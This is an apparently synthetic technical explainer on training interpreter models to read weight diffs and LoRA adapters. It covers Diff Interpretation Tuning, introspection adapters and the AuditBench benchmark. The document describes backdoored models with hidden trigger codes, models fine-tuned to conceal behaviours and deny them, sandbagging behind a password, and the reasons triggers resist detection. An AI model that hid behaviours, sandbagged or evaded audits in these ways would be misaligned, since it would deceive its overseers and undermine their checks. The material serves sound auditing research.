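# Training interpreters to read model weights, LoRA adapters, weight diffs and attention patterns

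## What an interpreter can read: activations, attention patterns, weights and weight diffs

Interpretability research tries to find out what a neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Most of its methods give a person something to interpret, such as a list of active features or a diagram of a circuit. Some researchers instead train a second model, called an interpreter or meta-model, to explain the first, which is called the subject model. The interpreter receives part of the subject model's internals and either answers questions about the subject model in ordinary language or predicts some property of it.

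The best-known interpreters read activations, the numbers a language model computes as it processes a text. Researchers have also begun to train interpreters on material that does not depend on the input text: a model's full set of weights, the changes fine-tuning makes to those weights, and LoRA adapters, which store such changes in compact form. Attention patterns, which do depend on the input text, are another candidate.

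A typical use would be an audit. Suppose a company downloads a fine-tuned model that its developer describes as a customer service assistant, and wants to know what else the fine-tuning changed. The company can test the model only on prompts that somebody thinks of, but it also has all the changed weights, and everything the fine-tuning did is somewhere in them.

### The parts of one small transformer layer

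A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, called its embedding. Each layer in turn adds to these vectors, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's output. Researchers call the running sum at each token position the residual stream.

Real layers are too large to picture, so this example uses a layer whose vectors have 8 numbers. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) used tiny transformers of this width as subject models. The example layer has two attention heads and a feed-forward block with 16 hidden units. Its input is the four tokens "the", "cat", "sat" and "down".

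The attention half of the layer moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three 8-by-8 matrices to get a query, a key and a value, and each head uses 4 of the 8 numbers in each. The head then computes how much each token draws from itself and from each earlier token. The share that token i draws from token j is exp(q·k/2), where q is token i's query and k is token j's key, divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens up to and including i. (The 2 is the square root of the head's size, 4.) For "sat", the shares might be 0.1 for "the", 0.8 for "cat" and 0.1 for "sat" itself. The head's attention pattern for this input has four rows of these shares, one for each token. The head mixes the value vectors in these proportions, and a fourth 8-by-8 matrix converts the heads' mixtures into vectors that the layer adds to the residual stream.

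The feed-forward half handles each token separately. One matrix expands the token's 8 numbers to 16, a nonlinear function pushes most of the negative ones towards zero, and another matrix reduces the 16 numbers back to 8. The layer again adds the result to the token's existing numbers.

The entries of these six matrices are the layer's weights, or parameters. Four matrices have 64 entries each and two have 128, for a total of 512, not counting a few small terms. After training, the weights stay the same for every input. The vectors that the layer outputs are called activations, and they change with the input. For this four-token sentence, they contain 32 numbers in total.

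Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller dataset, to give it a new skill or manner. The weight diff is the new weights minus the old ones. In a full-parameter fine-tune, every weight can change, so the diff of the small layer has 512 numbers, as many as the layer itself.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way to fine-tune a model that trains fewer numbers than full fine-tuning. It freezes each original matrix W and learns the change to it as a product of two thin matrices, B times A. With rank 1 on an 8-by-8 matrix, A is a single row of 8 numbers and B is a single column of 8, so the change takes 16 numbers instead of 64. The changed matrix turns an incoming vector x into Wx + B(Ax). Here Ax is one number, which measures how strongly x points along the direction stored in A, and the layer adds the direction stored in B, scaled by that number. A rank-8 adapter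 does the same with eight pairs of directions. The adapter file doesn't record what any of these directions means.

| Object | Numbers in the small layer | Same for every input? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 512 | yes |
| Weight diff of a full-parameter fine-tune | 512 | yes |
| Rank-1 LoRA adapter on all six matrices | 112 | yes |
| Activations leaving the layer | 8 per token | no |
| Attention patterns | 10 shares per head for four tokens | no |

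### How an activation oracle works

An activation vector has the same width as a token embedding, so a language model can take one in place of a word and process it together with the words of a question. Two early methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE, did this with a copy of the subject model that had no extra training for the task. The results were brittle because activations from the middle of a model are distributed quite differently from the embeddings that the first layer normally receives.

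In *LatentQA*, first posted in December 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) trained a copy of the subject model to answer open-ended questions about the subject model's activations in natural language, a task they also call LatentQA. No one had a collection of activations labelled with correct descriptions, so they made one. They put an instruction in front of an ordinary question, as in "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?", and recorded the subject model's activations. A second language model wrote questions and answers about the resulting behaviour, for instance that the assistant will speak like a pirate. They then trained the interpreter to give the answer when it received the activations and the question. The dataset had 16,732 items, of which 4,670 were built on goals, 3,359 on personas and 8,703 on pieces of information in the prompt.

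Activations recorded over the words of the instruction still contain those words almost verbatim, so an interpreter could learn to copy them out without learning anything about the model's state. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues withheld those activations for part of the data and supplied only the ones over "What color is the sky?", which contain information about the pirate only to the extent that attention has carried the instruction forward.

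The interpreter started as a copy of the subject model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and received the subject model's layer 15 activations at its own layer 0. In one test, the subject model played one of 25 scientists, none of whom had appeared in the interpreter's training. The interpreter had to help identify the scientist using only activations over the user's words. It beat GPT-4, which saw the whole conversation, by 18.7 percentage points. It beat SelfIE, which does not train the interpreter, by 77.3 points, so most of the improvement came from training.

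In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) broadened the training data to try to build an interpreter that could answer questions very unlike those it was trained on. They call such a model an activation oracle.

1. The researcher runs the subject model on a text and records its activations at one or more tokens in some layer.
2. The researcher writes a prompt for the oracle with the layer number, one placeholder per recorded vector, and a question. For three vectors from layer 18 it might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where the first three question marks are the placeholders.
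3. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each recorded vector v to the vector h that already stands at its placeholder, scaled to the same length: the new vector is h + |h| × v/|v|.
4. The remaining layers process the placeholders and the question together, and the oracle writes its answer.
5. In training, the software compares that answer with the known one and adjusts the oracle, itself by means of a LoRA adapter.

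For the LatentQA interpreter, Pan and colleagues insert the vector at the embedding itself, overwriting what was there. Karvonen and colleagues insert it slightly later, and they add it instead of overwriting because overwriting made the oracle's activations grow too large during training. Short descriptions of their method often put the insertion at the embedding. The scaling in step 3 lets one oracle accept vectors from different layers without separate calibration for each.

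The training examples come from three sources. The first is LatentQA's set of questions about planted instructions, and the second is seven existing text-classification datasets reworded as yes-or-no questions. In the third, the oracle receives the activations over a run of 1 to 20 tokens and must predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after it. This task needs no labels, so any body of text can supply unlimited examples. The full mixture has about a million examples, and training on it took only 10 hours on an H100 graphics processor for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights.

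The paper's opening example is a model fine-tuned to play Taboo, which means giving hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The researcher records the activation just before the model replies, passes it to the oracle, and asks for the word. Taboo was one of four auditing tasks, and the oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of them, though they often guess wrong and show no sign of doubt when they do. The oracles were trained only on activations from the original model, but they also worked on its fine-tuned versions.

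### Why read the weights

To use an activation oracle, someone must first choose a text to run through the model. Kabra and colleagues call such methods reactive. Their main concern is backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. For example, a model might sabotage its code only when a request mentions a certain company. Unless a tester happens to mention that company, the activations involved in the sabotage never occur, so an interpreter can't read them.

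Weights, together with the architecture, determine what the model computes on every input, including inputs that no tester tries. That matters for rare failures as well as planted ones, since a model may have a very small chance of drifting into a harmful state that no sample of ordinary conversations would show. Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which, in 96% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation.

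The argument establishes that the information is present, but not that anyone can extract it, just as someone can have a program's machine code without knowing what the program will do. In the extreme case, which comes from cryptography, no efficient procedure can trigger a model's backdoor, so every method that relies on triggering it fails. Kabra and colleagues cite earlier work on such backdoors as part of their case for examining weights directly. But they expect that detecting these backdoors would require an interpreter that can carry out parts of the subject model's computation itself. Searching for unusual statistics in the weights would probably not be enough.

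Kabra and colleagues cite older evidence that weights contain readable information. This work, from 2020, predicted the accuracy of trained networks from simple statistics of their weights, without running the networks on any data, and explained at least 98% of the variation. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a field that has since grown around this idea and treats trained weights as a new kind of data, alongside images or text. But the 2020 result concerned populations of small networks, and it predicted a single number, which is much less informative than a description in words of what a network has learned.

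### The proposal to extend activation oracles

The method for training an activation oracle doesn't require the inserted vectors to be activations. Rows of a weight matrix or weight diff, columns of a LoRA adapter's B matrix, and rows of an attention pattern are also vectors. One could feed any of these to a language model, follow them with a question, and train it on known answers. The question might be as ambitious as what political biases the model under study has, or how it represents addition.

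iter.ca's *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights*, a short set of rough notes, makes this proposal for whole models under the name "weight oracle". Its attraction is that a reader of weights could in principle cover all of a model's behaviour, where current methods mostly explain behaviour that someone has already observed. The author is openly unsure that it can work. Activations from one model share a common structure, whereas two separately trained models probably represent the same concept in quite different ways, and the notes offer no good solution to that.

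The author regards training as the weakest part of the idea. Pan and colleagues could plant an answer by adding a sentence to a prompt and running the model once, but planting an answer in weights requires training a model for each example. The author suggests training many models to follow randomly generated flow charts, then teaching the oracle to recover each flow chart from the weights. The oracle could also be trained to predict, from the weights alone, the findings of existing interpretability tools such as linear probes (simple classifiers that detect one property in a model's activations). The author hopes that either skill would carry over to models that weren't built for this training, but the notes contain no evidence yet that it would. A single layer or attention head would be a more modest target, and an adapter more modest still.

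### The size problem in numbers

Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 8 billion weights and a context window (the longest input it can take in at once) of 131,072 tokens. An interpreter built on the same model that used one token per weight could take in 0.0016% of a subject model of its own size.

Activation oracles already pack numbers more densely by putting a whole vector into one token position. For Llama-3.1-8B, that means 4,096 numbers per token. iter.ca calculates that a full context of 131,072 tokens could hold about 537 million weights this way, or 6.7% of the model. Reading the whole model would take fifteen full contexts. A million-token context at the same width would hold a little over half the weights, and a larger interpreter with wider vectors would hold more.

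It is less clear whether a model could use tokens that each hold so many weights. An ordinary token picks out one entry from a vocabulary of about 128,000, which takes 17 bits, and the 4,096 numbers at its position can hold far more. iter.ca argues that the layers need the spare room to store what they compute about the input. Attention also works best when each position holds one fairly specific thing. With 4,096 unrelated weights at one position, the few that matter for a question are hard to single out. The notes tentatively favour letting the interpreter learn its own conversion from blocks of weights to vectors, but don't explain how to build it.

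The other option is to compress the weights. Rounding them to fewer digits saves some space. So does singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions ranked by strength, so that one can keep only the strongest pairs. Both methods lose information, and nobody can say in advance that the lost part is harmless, since it could include a backdoor that changes the weights only slightly.

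A LoRA adapter is already small, whereas the diff of a full-parameter fine-tune is as large as the model. *From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) uses rank-8 adapters on seven matrices in each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, or 252 matrices in all. Each matrix gets eight pairs of vectors, so an adapter consists of 252 × 8 × 2 = 4,032 vectors. These contain about 21.8 million numbers, roughly a quarter of one percent of the model's size. At one vector per token, an adapter would fill about 3% of a 131,072-token context, although the vectors average about 5,400 numbers and the longer ones need shrinking to fit in a token.

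### Two routes from weights to words

There are two quite different ways to get a description out of a weight change, and they fail for different reasons.

A weight reader takes weights as input. In *LoRAcles*, for example, a language model receives the weights of a LoRA adapter and answers questions about what the fine-tuning taught. The subject model never runs during the reading. Kabra and colleagues call an interpreter in this position an "external auditor."

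An introspection adapter gets a fine-tuned model to describe how fine-tuning changed it. It is an additional LoRA adapter that researchers train across many fine-tuned models whose changes they know. They then add it to a new fine-tuned model and ask that model what the fine-tuning did. In the small layer, each matrix becomes W + BA + B′A′, where BA is the change under investigation and B′A′ is the introspection adapter, which is the same for every subject model. The change is not passed in as input, so it doesn't have to fit into a context window, which largely removes the size problem. The change also need not be a LoRA.

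Swadha and colleagues explain why running the changed model should be easier than reading the weight change directly. A weight change ΔW affects the output only through the products ΔW·h, where h is the activations that reach the changed matrix. A weight reader receives ΔW but not h, so to describe what the change does, it must in effect learn to simulate the rest of the network. It has to learn this from a limited set of labelled adapters, often a few thousand. A model that runs with the change in place already computes these products, so the added adapter only has to put their effect into words.

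The drawback of an introspection adapter is that it depends on the changed model's own account. If fine-tuning trained the model to deny some behaviour, the adapter has to overcome that training from inside the same model. A weight reader does not face this problem in the same form, because the subject model takes no part in writing the answer. However, a weight reader may have learned only which answers are common across adapters. Researchers therefore rerun an interpreter with the wrong adapter and check that its answers change. This test is useful for both methods.

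Five obstacles recur across these systems:

- size, which is worst for whole models and full-parameter diffs;
- labels, since each training example needs a model whose changes somebody already knows;
- symmetries, meaning that different stored numbers can give exactly the same behaviour, as when one reorders a layer's attention heads;
- dependence on one base model, whose representations the interpreter learns and another model may not share;
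- checking the answers, because a fluent description can be a guess.

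## Diff Interpretation Tuning: a fine-tuned model describes its own weight diff

Introspection adapters began with a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT). Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, first posted in October 2025. An earlier version appears in Goel's master's thesis (2025), *Learning to Interpret Language Model Diffs*.

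### The task: WeightDiffQA

Pan and colleagues defined LatentQA as answering questions about activations. Goel and colleagues define a similar task for weight changes, called WeightDiffQA. A method is given a language model M, a fine-tuned version M′, and a question q about how the two differ, and must answer in ordinary language. They count a method as understanding a diff if its answers are correct, and as understanding it comprehensively if it can answer any question about the diff.

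They chose WeightDiffQA partly because they could check the answers. Interpretability researchers often can't tell how good an explanation is, because nobody knows the true one. With weight diffs, a researcher can decide on the answer first and then fine-tune a model to make it true. For example, it is easy to train a model to keep bringing up basketball, and the solver then has to work backwards from the trained model to "basketball". The task also suits the search for backdoors and poisoned training data, because the solver needs only the original and fine-tuned models, even if the fine-tuning data is secret or too large for anyone to read.

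The definition doesn't limit the size of the diff. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, the authors note that M could be a network with random weights and M′ the finished model, in which case WeightDiffQA would mean answering questions about the whole finished model. Their experiments use much simpler diffs, each making one change that a single answer can fully describe.

### Training the adapter

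DIT needs a collection of fine-tuned models with known changes, all made from the same base model. Each training example is a triplet of a fine-tuned model Mᵢ, a question qᵢ and the correct answer yᵢ. The training software adds a LoRA adapter A to Mᵢ, gives the combined model the question, and adjusts A to make the correct answer more probable. Mᵢ itself stays frozen, and the same A has to work for every model in the collection. Formally, training minimises

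L(A) = (1/n) × Σᵢ ℓ(Mᵢ ⊕ A, qᵢ, yᵢ)

where n is the number of triplets and Mᵢ ⊕ A is the fine-tuned model with the adapter added. The function ℓ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for language models:

ℓ(model, q, y) = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the correct answer, and P is the probability the model gives to that token after the question and the earlier tokens of the answer. Suppose the correct answer has two tokens and the combined model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. The loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.8, or about 0.92. It would be zero if the model gave both tokens a probability of 1.

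In the experiments, every triplet for a given adapter has the same question. One model should answer "NBA" and another "hip hop", even though both have the same prompt and adapter. Only the diff distinguishes them, so training can't lower the loss very far unless A makes the answer depend on the diff.

Goel and colleagues also derive this design from the point of view of an interpreter. An interpreter of weight diffs could start as a copy of M, and the simplest way to give such a copy a diff δ is to add δ to its weights, which requires no special encoder. The order of the additions makes no difference, so

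(M ⊕ A) ⊕ δ = (M ⊕ δ) ⊕ A.

The left side, an interpreter that receives a diff, and the right side, a fine-tuned model that describes itself, are the same network. Later work has kept this set-up, and *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats it as the standard formulation.

### A basketball fan behind a trigger phrase

The main test uses models that act as fans of some topic, but only after a trigger phrase. One of them, a fine-tune of Qwen3-8B, acts as a fan of the NBA.

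The researchers had ChatGPT list 100 categories and GPT-4o mini suggest 100 topics for each, which left 7,930 topics after they removed duplicates. They used 4,660 for training and another 100, including the NBA, for testing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 270 everyday questions on subjects such as food and economics. The researchers then had GPT-4o mini answer all of them, telling it to be a big fan of the NBA and to refer to it in every answer.

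The NBA model learns to give these answers only when the user's message begins with "Your SEP code is 432", followed by three more digits that vary. The code is arbitrary, and each model has its own first three digits. If a user gives the right code and asks whether LLMs are smart, the model compares them to the star players on an NBA team and mentions LeBron James. With a wrong code, such as 123456, or no code, it answers like an ordinary assistant.

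To get this behaviour, the researchers trained each model on three versions of its prompts. With the correct code, a cross-entropy loss trains the model to give the fan's answer. With a wrong code or none, the loss is the KL divergence from the base model, which measures how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ. The version without a code counts five times as much as either of the others. Without the code, the trained model is therefore hard to tell from the original.

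Each diff is a rank-1 LoRA on all the linear layers. The researchers trained several at once on the same GPU, which reduced training to 42 seconds and about 2 cents per model for Qwen3-8B. At that rate, all 4,760 would cost about $112, not counting the text they were trained on. Labelled models are cheap to make for behaviours this simple, but making them varied is much harder, because each label has to be something a researcher can describe in a prompt and another model can act out.

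The DIT adapter is a rank-16 LoRA. At test time, the researchers add it to the NBA model, which was not in the adapter's training set, and ask "What topic were you trained on?" without any code. The correct answer is "NBA".

### Scores on hidden topics

Another model, o4-mini, scored each guess from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (the same topic, even if worded differently). For example, the guess "Artistic Expression" gets a 4 when the topic is art exhibitions, and "Looping" gets a 2 when the topic is the Möbius strip.

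For comparison, the researchers put the same question to the fine-tuned models without the adapter. They also asked each model 20 everyday questions and had o4-mini guess the topic from the answers. They then repeated the 20 questions with the correct trigger code in front of each, to see how much a tester who knew the code could find out.

| Base model | Direct question | 20 questions | DIT adapter | 20 questions with the trigger |
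|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.17 | 2.12 | 4.29 | 4.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.21 | 1.38 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.08 | 1.82 | 4.71 | 4.72 |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.17 | 1.46 | 4.14 | 4.62 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.12 | 1.55 | 4.82 | 4.62 |

On the three larger models, the adapter did about as well without the trigger as asking the 20 questions did with it. It was less reliable on the two smallest, and on Gemma3-1B 16% of its guesses got the lowest score. The 100 test topics all differ, so an adapter that ignored the diff and gave a popular answer every time would have scored close to 1. The ranking of the methods stayed the same when the researchers replaced o4-mini's scores with a numerical measure of how similar two phrases are.

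The researchers also tested a stronger baseline, an agent built on GPT-5.1 that could send up to 20 messages to both the original and the fine-tuned model. Without the trigger, it did worse than the 20 fixed questions. Those questions came from the same batch as the training questions, and the researchers suspect that the hidden behaviour shows up more easily on messages that resemble the training data. Even with 100 messages, the agent did poorly on Qwen3-4B.

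These comparisons favour the adapter in one respect, because it had trained on 4,660 models with the same kind of secret behind the same kind of phrase. An auditor examining an unknown model will rarely have a comparable training set. However, the adapter did not need all 4,660 models. On Qwen3-4B, training on 1,165 gave an average score of 4.73, close to the 4.78 with the full set. The average was 3.78 with 145 models and 2.32 with 36.

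### News headlines

The second test requires a whole sentence instead of a topic of a word or two. The researchers generated 8,860 news headlines, such as one about a championship dragon boat race at Vancouver's multicultural summer celebration. For each headline, they had GPT-4o mini write 100 stories, with instructions to spread the content over many sentences, put filler between them and never write a sentence that looked like the headline. They then trained a rank-8 LoRA to produce these stories in response to "Please generate a short news story." The fine-tuned model never saw the headline, so the adapter had to summarise rather than recall a sentence.

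The researchers trained a new DIT adapter on 8,760 of these diffs, with the question "What news headline have you been trained on?", and tested it on the other 100. It scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B. Without the adapter, the fine-tuned models scored 1.00 on the same question, and asking them 20 questions about their training data raised their scores only to 1.98 and 2.25.

Asking the fine-tuned model for a short news story and having o4-mini summarise it was a much stronger baseline, scoring 3.65 and 4.11. The adapter's lead over this baseline is fairly small because these models have no trigger, so anyone with the right prompt can get their story. But an auditor would have to think of that prompt, whereas the question put to the adapted model doesn't depend on it.

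The adapter sometimes gets details right but the event wrong. When a headline said that officials had diverted library renovation money to road repairs, it answered that officials had delayed road repairs after someone redirected the funds. For a headline about a coalition that got armed officers removed from schools, it answered that a coalition had got school uniforms removed. Its answer about the dragon boat race got full marks, although it included a crowd of over 10,000 that the headline doesn't mention. All of these answers read equally well. The authors' forum post lists the lack of any guarantee that an answer is correct among the method's main weaknesses, and notes that models can make things up or, more speculatively, deceive.

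### Higher ranks and full-parameter fine-tunes

All the hidden-topic diffs used in training had rank 1. When the researchers tested the same adapters on new diffs with ranks from 2 to 64, the scores hardly changed, staying between 4.54 and 4.79 on Qwen3-4B and between 4.80 and 4.88 on Gemma3-4B. A higher-rank diff is no harder to supply, because the adapter never receives the diff as input.

Full-parameter fine-tunes gave mixed results. The average score was 4.58 on Gemma3-4B but only 2.75 on Qwen3-4B, where 43% of the answers got the lowest score and 31% the highest. The Qwen models had learned their topics, because asking them 20 questions with the trigger still revealed the topics, with a score of 4.53. However, when the researchers put the trigger before the adapter's own question and left out the adapter, the score was 1.88, compared with 3.28 for the rank-1 diffs. Full fine-tunes may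 connect the topic less strongly to that question, which would leave the adapter less to work with. Goel and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they do rule out a lack of adapter capacity, since adapters with ranks up to 128 did no better on full-parameter diffs than the rank-16 adapter.

### One question and one kind of change

WeightDiffQA allows any question, but each DIT adapter in these experiments learned to answer only one, so DIT worked more like a detector with text output than an interpreter that answers whatever question a user asks.

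Each adapter also works only on the kind of diff it was trained on. The researchers tested the topic adapter on the news diffs and the news adapter on the topic diffs, converting the answers to the right format so that style wouldn't lower the scores. On Qwen3-4B, the topic adapter fell from 4.76 on its own task to 1.25 on news, and the news adapter fell from 4.22 to 1.22. The results on Gemma3-4B were just as bad. Without an adapter, the models scored between 1.00 and 1.21, so training on one task barely helped with the other.

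Goel and colleagues blame the small, uniform training data. Later evidence at least partly supports this. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) achieved much broader transfer with larger models, more varied diffs and an extra stage of training. Goel and colleagues also see two problems that more data might not solve. The combined model has no access to the original model for comparison, and the adapter may interfere with the change it is supposed to describe. Harder questions might also require the model to reason at length before it answers, which would probably require reinforcement learning.

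### Why the adapter cannot name the trigger

An auditor who finds a hidden behaviour will also want to know what triggers it. Goel and colleagues therefore trained more adapters on the same hidden-topic diffs, this time to name the three-digit trigger code instead of the topic. On each of the five base models, the adapters named the right code for 0 of 100 test models. This is no better than chance, since random guessing would get 0.5 right out of 500 on average.

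The researchers suggest that finding the trigger may be inherently harder than finding the topic. The model only has to activate some version of the hidden behaviour and report what comes up to name the topic, but to name the trigger it may have to work backwards through whatever the diff uses to recognise the code. A check that is easy to run can be very hard to reverse. The researchers compare this to a short program that hashes its input with SHA-256 and returns "yes" if the result matches a stored value and "no" otherwise. Anyone who reads the program can see its two possible outputs, but finding an input that produces "yes" is very hard because cryptographic hash functions are designed so that nobody can recover the input from the result.

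They call this partly speculation, and the analogy makes the task look harder than it was in their experiment. There are only 1,000 three-digit codes, so someone who knew the format could try them all and see which one makes the model bring up basketball. The adapter can't do that, because it has to answer straight after reading a question that contains no code. Without a code in the question, the part of the diff that recognises 432 also has little to act on, which probably makes the trigger harder to find. A weight reader such as *LoRAcles* receives that part of the diff whatever the prompt is, so triggers are an interesting test for it.

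Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, give a different explanation for why models with backdoors can't name their triggers. They attribute it to the reversal curse, the tendency of language models to learn a fact in one direction and fail to use it in the other. Fine-tuning trains the model to go from the trigger to the bad behaviour, but not from the behaviour to the trigger. Other researchers had proposed adding reversed examples to the fine-tuning data. Shen and colleagues tried this on two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, and it barely helped. The best of 200 guesses overlapped with the true trigger by an average of only 2% on one model and 4% on the other.

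The reversal curse probably doesn't explain all of DIT's failure, since those adapters had thousands of examples of getting from a diff to its code. Shen and colleagues succeeded with a form of search. They had the model generate a possible trigger, attached it to ten prompts, and used reinforcement learning to reward short triggers that produced the bad behaviour. After a while, the model quite abruptly began to output its real trigger. This method requires a separate training run for each suspect model, and the tester must already know what the bad behaviour is. A DIT adapter might identify that behaviour, and Goel and colleagues suggest combining introspection with search.

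### How the adapter might work

Nobody has established how a DIT adapter produces its answers, or whether it is better to think of it as interpreting weights or activations. The adapter for Qwen3-4B makes its largest changes in the second half of the network, as do the diffs it describes. The layers that change most vary from diff to diff, so the adapter probably doesn't read the answer from one fixed place.

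A commenter on the forum post noticed that all the training triggers have the same form, and guessed that the adapter imitates the trigger and then makes the model name whatever concept this brings up, instead of talking about it. If so, more varied triggers could be much harder to deal with, because no single imitation would work for all of them. One author replied with a similar intuition, that the adapter brings out the concept and puts it in the right format.

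The researchers tested the original adapter on new Qwen3-4B models whose trigger was a zero-width space, an invisible character that looks nothing like a SEP code. It scored 4.66 with the character at the start of the message and 4.58 with it at a random position, compared with 4.76 for the usual codes. An adapter that only imitated the words "Your SEP code is" should have failed this test, so this one seems to bring out the hidden topic in some more general way. However, the new models were otherwise made with the same recipe as the ones in training. The paper says that handling a wider range of triggers would probably take more varied training data, and it calls the rarest triggers and behaviours an open problem.

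The commenter also proposed replacing the adapter with a single vector added to the activations, which would be easier to study. The authors hadn't tried this, but they described a related experiment that failed. They had trained a soft prompt, a series of vectors that stand in for words at the input, to make the original model behave like a fine-tuned one. The original model then behaved very much like the fine-tuned one, but the vectors resembled neither the change made by the fine-tuning nor its trigger.

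## Introspection adapters and WaXup: reports from models trained to hide their behaviour

A DIT adapter works only on the kind of diff in its training set, and the models in those experiments had not been trained to avoid describing themselves. An auditor can't assume either condition holds. Two later projects also train one adapter across many fine-tuned models, but test it on unfamiliar behaviours in models trained not to reveal them.

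### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 56 such models. All of them play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular situations. One model makes up citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety, and another gives only positive feedback when the user is a researcher from Anthropic.

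There are four models for each behaviour, because the researchers combined two ways of instilling it with two ways of training the model not to confess. To instill a behaviour, they fine-tuned the model on one of two datasets:

- **Transcripts:** 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Synthetic documents:** 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. The model reads descriptions of the behaviour and then adopts it when it plays PRISM-4.

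After this stage, many of the models confessed their hidden behaviour when asked a general question. The researchers therefore used an automated attacker to collect confessions and another model to rewrite them without the revealing parts. They then trained half of the benchmark's models on the rewritten answers with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained the other half with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which uses the rewritten answers as good examples and the original confessions as bad ones. The models trained with KTO confessed less often than those trained with SFT.

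The main set of 56 models uses Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues also made a second set from Qwen3-14B with the same data, and WaXup's reported results come from these smaller models.

### The verbalization rate

To test an adapter, researchers add it to a subject model and ask the model a fixed set of general questions, such as whether it has any unusual characteristics. Another language model then judges whether each answer identifies the true behaviour. The verbalization rate is the percentage of answers that do. The WaXup experiments used 50 answers to calculate this rate.

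The grading is fairly generous. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) instructed the grader to accept any answer that would help an auditor with no prior knowledge discover the behaviour, so pointing to the right subject area can be enough. The grader's marks matched a human's on 89 of 100 answers. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the success rate also covers only true positives. If 20% of the answers are right, the other 80% might be harmless generalities or confident descriptions of behaviours the model doesn't have, and the auditor doesn't know which answers to believe.

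### Eight categories of training models

Shenoy and colleagues trained their adapters on 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories, a much more varied collection than DIT's topics and headlines.

| Category | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally makes up a time of day |
| Backdoors | 100 | Adds errors, but only when fixing spelling |
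| Heuristic following | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roleplay | 100 | Downplays fire risks |
| Benign roleplay | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |
| Obscured malign behaviour | 56 | Builds unhealthy dependence, with harmless quirks as distractions |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only when given a password |

To keep the adapter from relying on shortcuts, the researchers removed statements of the behaviour from some of the training data. For example, they rewrote the heuristic-following answers so that the model chose the cheapest home without stating the rule. The backdoor data included prompts with unused triggers, paired with normal answers. In the rare-quirk data, only 6 to 15% of the answers showed the quirk.

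The first stage of adapter training uses the same supervised loss as DIT, but each model has about 100 different questions instead of one, and the correct answer is a first-person sentence, such as "I downplay fire risks to cause harm."

### Learning from wrong reports

Supervised training uses only correct answers, so Shenoy and colleagues added a second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), to make specific wrong answers less likely. They held back 10% of the training models from the first stage, collected the adapter's answers on them, and had a judge score each answer from 1 to 10. Because the adapter had not learned the right answers for these models, its mistakes on them should resemble the ones it would make on a new model.

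Suppose a model deliberately does badly on number theory. The report "I sandbag on math problems" scores 7, because it is right but not specific. "I try to be helpful" is true of any assistant and scores about 3, and a description of some unrelated behaviour scores 1 or 2. The researchers then formed pairs from a preferred answer y⁺ with a score of at least 7 and a rejected answer y⁻ at least 2 points lower. They also paired true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. For each pair, the standard DPO loss is

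−log σ(β × [log(P(y⁺)/P₀(y⁺)) − log(P(y⁻)/P₀(y⁻))])

Here P is the probability that the model with the adapter gives to an answer, and P₀ is that probability before this stage. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the pairs count. The loss falls when the model prefers y⁺ over y⁻ more strongly than it did before this stage. In a comparison on Llama 3.3 70B, this stage raised the verbalization rate on held-out models from the training categories and on AuditBench.

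### Success with an investigator agent

AuditBench includes an investigator agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, that chats with a subject model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeds if any guess is right. Researchers can test a tool by checking whether the agent succeeds more often with it. Shenoy and colleagues report that on the Llama models, the agent succeeded 59% of the time with an introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with activation oracles, the best of the earlier tools that look inside the model.

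The lead over the other tools has since almost disappeared. In the current version of their paper, Sheshadri and colleagues report a 58.0% success rate with scaffolded text completion. The agent succeeds 35.5% of the time with no extra tool. In scaffolded text completion, an auxiliary model writes many fragments of text, and the subject model continues them outside the usual chat format, where it may reveal things it wouldn't reveal as an assistant. The method doesn't require access to the weights or a collection of training models.

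The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 Llama models. But its average verbalization rate on AuditBench depends on the choice of training models. The rate fell from 40.5% to 25.6% when Shenoy and colleagues included the benign roleplay models in supervised training. They suspect that the adapter had learned to expect harmless behaviour.

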